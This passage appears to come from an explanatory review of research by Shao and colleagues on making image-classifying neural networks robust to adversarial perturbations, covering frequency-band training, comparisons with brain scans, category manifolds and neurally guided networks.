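The 2023 proposal was to make the network's channel as narrow as the human one. Even with the right band, the experiment by Shao and colleagues would not quite have tested this, because they did not measure any network's channel with noise. They showed that attacks on the trained networks had more of their power in the target band than attacks on ordinary networks did.

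Training can increase a network's reliance on the target band without making it less vulnerable to noise at other frequencies. Suppose attacks on an ordinary network put 25 per cent of their power into the target band and 50 per cent into the octave above it, and training changes these figures to 35 and 40. Reliance on the target band has risen by 10 points, but 65 per cent of the power still lies outside it, and noise there might do as much damage as before. The training gave the networks little reason to abandon the other frequencies, because at least half of the pictures in the human-channel condition were intact. A network could learn to use every band in those and the human band in the rest. The attacks also used intact pictures, on which such a network would still use every band.

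On the other hand, scrambled gratings resemble noise, so networks trained on them may have become more tolerant of noise outside the target band. If so, their channels did narrow, and the loss of robustness would be direct evidence against the proposal. Running the masking test on these networks, with the later rule for channel width, would show whether their channels narrowed.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one the paper draws about "the human channel", but it is still useful. Altering a network's training images to make it rely more on one middle band of frequencies does not make it robust. A strong correlation across guided networks also did not predict what happened when the researchers changed that reliance directly.

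### Robustness as a matter of arrangement

Shao and colleagues think that frequency training teaches a network where to look but not what to extract. To test this, they compared the networks with brain scans. For every pair among 1,000 photographs, they calculated the distance between the two responses in a brain area and in the network's last layer before its answer. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of 499,500 distances. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the brain area also tend to produce similar responses in the network.

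Most of the frequency-trained networks matched V1, V4 and TO about as well as ordinary networks did. The strong mixed-blur networks matched V1 and V4 slightly better, though far less well than the guided networks. The guided networks had an advantage because they were trained to match the responses of the same participant whose scans were used in the comparison. Their results show how closely a network can match these areas, but the comparison provides little evidence about whether a closer match makes a network robust.

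The group prefers an explanation based on how a network arranges its responses. Its responses to pictures of dogs form a cloud of points in the space of possible responses, which researchers call a category manifold, and its responses to pictures of trucks form another. Suppose the centres of the two clouds are 10 units apart. If each cloud extends 4 units from its centre, the gap between them is 2 units, and a small shift may move the response to a dog across the boundary. If each extends only 2 units, the gap is 6. On this view, a preference for certain frequencies is a by-product, because the features that stay stable within a category and differ between categories happen to lie at those frequencies.

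Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, the 2025 revision of their paper on neural guidance. From early to late visual areas, the brain's category manifolds became smaller and easier to separate with a flat boundary. Guided networks acquired these properties, which predicted how much robustness each network gained. When the researchers guided networks with the brain's manifolds alone, later areas again gave larger gains.

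That last step is an intervention, so it is better evidence than the correlation, although it reproduced the order of the gains and not necessarily their size. The account also comes close to restating the result, because a network whose categories stay well apart when an attacker perturbs the pictures is robust by definition. How the brain's responses lead a network to that arrangement still needs explaining.

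Smoothness alone does not seem to explain the guided networks' behaviour. In the original version of the paper, Shao and colleagues compared guided networks with networks made smoother by penalising large weights during training. A smoother network's error changes more slowly as the picture changes. At similar levels of smoothness, the guided networks better resisted perturbations computed on a different, unguided network. They also gave more shape answers on cue-conflict pictures, especially when guided by later areas.

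Shao and colleagues acknowledge that altering the training pictures may be the wrong way to give a network human frequency tuning. It shifts the whole network's preference, whereas neurons within one brain area prefer many different frequencies. Human tuning may also come from the structure of the visual system rather than from experience, in which case a network might need a built-in constraint. They note that Li and colleagues made a network more robust by placing a fixed blur in front of it, but object that the blur also alters the gradients an attacker follows, so part of the gain may come from making perturbations harder to find. The same objection would apply to a fixed band-pass filter at the human channel. Researchers can address it by running the attack for more steps and from more starting points, and by trying perturbations computed on other networks, until the accuracy stops falling.
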